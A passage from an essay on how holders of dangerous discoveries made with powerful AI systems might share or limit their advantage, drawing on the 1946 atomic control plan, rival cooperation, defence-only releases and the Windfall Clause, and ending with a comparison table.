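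Gidney (2026) was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, he explains that the most resource-intensive part of the attack is a multiplication, and that his team had already published a better way of multiplying in a paper about a different algorithm. Anyone who read both papers could combine them. Like Bostrom, he thought that announcing a hidden discovery helps others find it and can endanger the people who know it. He concluded that "we should just publish openly."

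His conclusion fits this case well because nobody yet has a quantum computer that could run the circuit. It is less convincing for an attack that works on ordinary computers, where publication could help thieves the same day. But his reasons for expecting rediscovery apply to both kinds of attack. People made both the original discovery and the rediscovery in this case, and a rival with a strong AI system might have needed less than two months.

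### The plan to give atomic energy to an international authority

The holders of a discovery could give up sole control of it instead of hiding it better. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946, while it was still the only country with atomic bombs.

The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, contributed many of the ideas. Their report, published in March 1946, rejected a simple ban enforced by inspectors. Reactors for electricity and reactors for bombs are similar, so inspectors would have to watch every country's plants for small diversions of material while each government suspected the others.

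The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as research with small reactors. Because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding anyone else building one would be a clear warning, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no government could seize them all. It would also do research on atomic explosives, because it could not recognise new dangers if other people knew more than it did.

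President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did in June 1946 with important changes. Baruch wanted guaranteed punishment for any country that broke the rules, and he wanted to stop countries from using a Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

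The Soviet Union objected to this order of events. Other countries would open their mines and give up their own atomic programmes while the United States kept its bombs, and if the arrangement collapsed halfway, only the Americans would have bombs. Even if the United States destroyed them all, it would still have the people who knew how to build more. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first, destroying existing bombs within three months, and working out controls later. The Americans would then have had to give up their lead before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

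Moscow also objected that America's friends held a majority in the United Nations, so an authority without a veto might do whatever Washington wanted, and that inspectors would see a great deal of Soviet industry. The United States made matters worse by testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Talks dragged on until the end of the decade.

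A fairer timetable might not have saved it. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and seems to have wanted a bomb of his own, whatever the Americans offered. Congress was also passing a law to keep atomic information secret even from Britain.

An international authority could in principle run the only unrestricted oracle and decide what to release. It would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. The leading laboratory could hand over its computers and withheld files, but its staff would still remember what they had learned. Checking compliance would probably be harder than in 1946. A data centre is about as visible as a uranium plant, but inspectors outside it cannot see what questions people inside are asking. The authority would also become the most powerful holder, so it would need logs, split keys and a no-use rule for its own staff.

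### Telling a rival

A smaller step is to share a particular finding with a competitor. Rival AI companies already cooperate to some extent. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. But the models were already public, and neither company had to give the other a valuable discovery.

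A second firm with the chemical process may bring the price down, unless the two firms collude. But when a second intelligence agency can break the cipher, outsiders are worse off because both agencies can read the same diplomat's messages, at least until one of them decides that protecting its own networks matters more than reading those messages.

Every new holder also makes a leak more likely. If each holder leaks at a rate of 0.05 a year, the secret lasts 20 years on average with one holder but only two years with ten. And if the process makes a weapon easier to build, each new holder could build one. Sharing with rivals therefore works best for answers that are valuable but not very dangerous, and the body probably had little reason to withhold those.

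### Releasing only the defence

Outsiders often need protection more than they need the discovery. A safer cipher or a warning about faulty brakes protects them without revealing the method. This goes further than giving selected defenders first access, because everyone gets the protection at once.

A warning is more useful when it says exactly who is in danger. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that in December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, urged users of Tornado Cash to withdraw their money. The foundation warned that ordinary computers could attack the cryptography behind the service, which hides who paid whom. Babbush and colleagues had already listed Tornado Cash as vulnerable, but only to somebody with a quantum computer, so its users might have thought they had years to withdraw.

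The foundation also said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. Anyone who had known this privately could no longer profit from other people's fear. Attackers could learn from the warning where to look, but users could withdraw their money almost at once, whereas a bank may need years to replace a cipher.

For some answers, releasing a defence would also reveal dangerous information. A government could restrict sales of an ingredient that turns the chemical process into a weapon, but weapon-makers would learn from the restriction which ingredient matters.

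Someone who finds a weakness can publish everything about it when nobody depends on the affected system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One seriously weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other works on a deliberately simplified version of AES, a very common cipher. By contrast, when Anthropic first described the software flaws Mythos Preview had found, it withheld the details of more than 99% of them because they had no fix yet.

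### Sharing the money

Outsiders could receive part of what a discovery earns even if it has to stay secret. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. The best time to sign is before anyone knows which company will make such profits. The promise then costs each company very little, because it will probably never have to pay.

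In one of the report's illustrations, a company pays nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1% of world output. It pays 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profits would give away $9 billion at the 1% rate and $200 billion at the 20% rate, for a total of $209 billion. A company with $100 billion in profits would give nothing.

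O'Keefe and his co-authors thought American corporate law would allow directors to sign such a promise, since it could earn the company goodwill from governments, staff and the public. Enforcing it would be harder, because a company could move its profits into a subsidiary that hadn't signed, and a company rich enough to owe hundreds of billions might be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

No major AI developer is publicly known to have signed the clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019, its first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and everything above the limits on investors' returns would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the limits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price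 rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This gave it a large fortune much earlier than the old limits would have. But if profits ever became enormous, it would receive roughly a quarter of the money above the old limits, instead of all of it.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to a January 2026 essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. That could be a great deal of money, but the pledge covers only their personal wealth, and the company can still keep its profits.

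None of these commitments fits withheld knowledge very well. A chemical process that earned $5 billion a year would give its holder a strong reason to keep it secret, but the income would fall far below the clause's threshold. A withholding body could instead require a separate account of the income from each withheld answer and give part of that income to customers or the public. An auditor would then have to work out how much of a factory's profit came from the answer. Some uses, such as an agency reading a diplomat's messages, would produce no income to share. Sharing the income could also create supporters of secrecy, because a government that relies on its share may be slow to ask whether the process is still too dangerous to publish.

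The table gives a rough judgement of how much each arrangement reduces the holders' advantages, assuming that people follow it.

| Arrangement | Intelligence advantage | Commercial advantage | Entrenchment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by machine | Little reduction if people read what the filter stops | Little reduction, for the same reason | Little reduction | Errors: some dangerous answers get out and harmless ones disappear |
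| Summaries and fragments | Large for reviewers, little for a sponsor that can get the full text | Some, but a summary is enough to trade on | Little | Errors: reviewers miss dangers that appear only in combination |
| Question logs | Little, if the agency keeps its own log | Large for repeated misuse, little for a single question | Some, if an outsider audits the leaders | Leaks: the log is a guide to the secrets |
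| Refusing to ask | Large only if every laboratory refuses | Large for the laboratory that refuses | Large only if every laboratory refuses | Delay: defenders learn of weaknesses late |
| Splitting the key | Some, until somebody asks the oracle again | Some, but the finders remember | Little | Errors and delay: trustees lose shares or block access in an emergency |
| Published hash | None | Some, by exposing false stories of later discovery | Little | Leaks: outsiders can guess a short file if it has no random number added |
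| International authority | Large if all the main powers join | Large if it releases useful answers to everyone | Large for states, but the authority may entrench itself | Delay: years of negotiation |
| Telling a rival | Removes the edge over the rival, not over outsiders | Large if the rivals compete on price | Some | Leaks: every new holder adds a risk |
| Releasing only the defence | Large for new messages, none for stored ones | Large for trading on the secret | Some | Leaks: attackers learn where to look |
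| Sharing the profits | None | Some, if an auditor can trace the income | Little unless the share is very large | Delay: recipients gain from keeping the secret longer |
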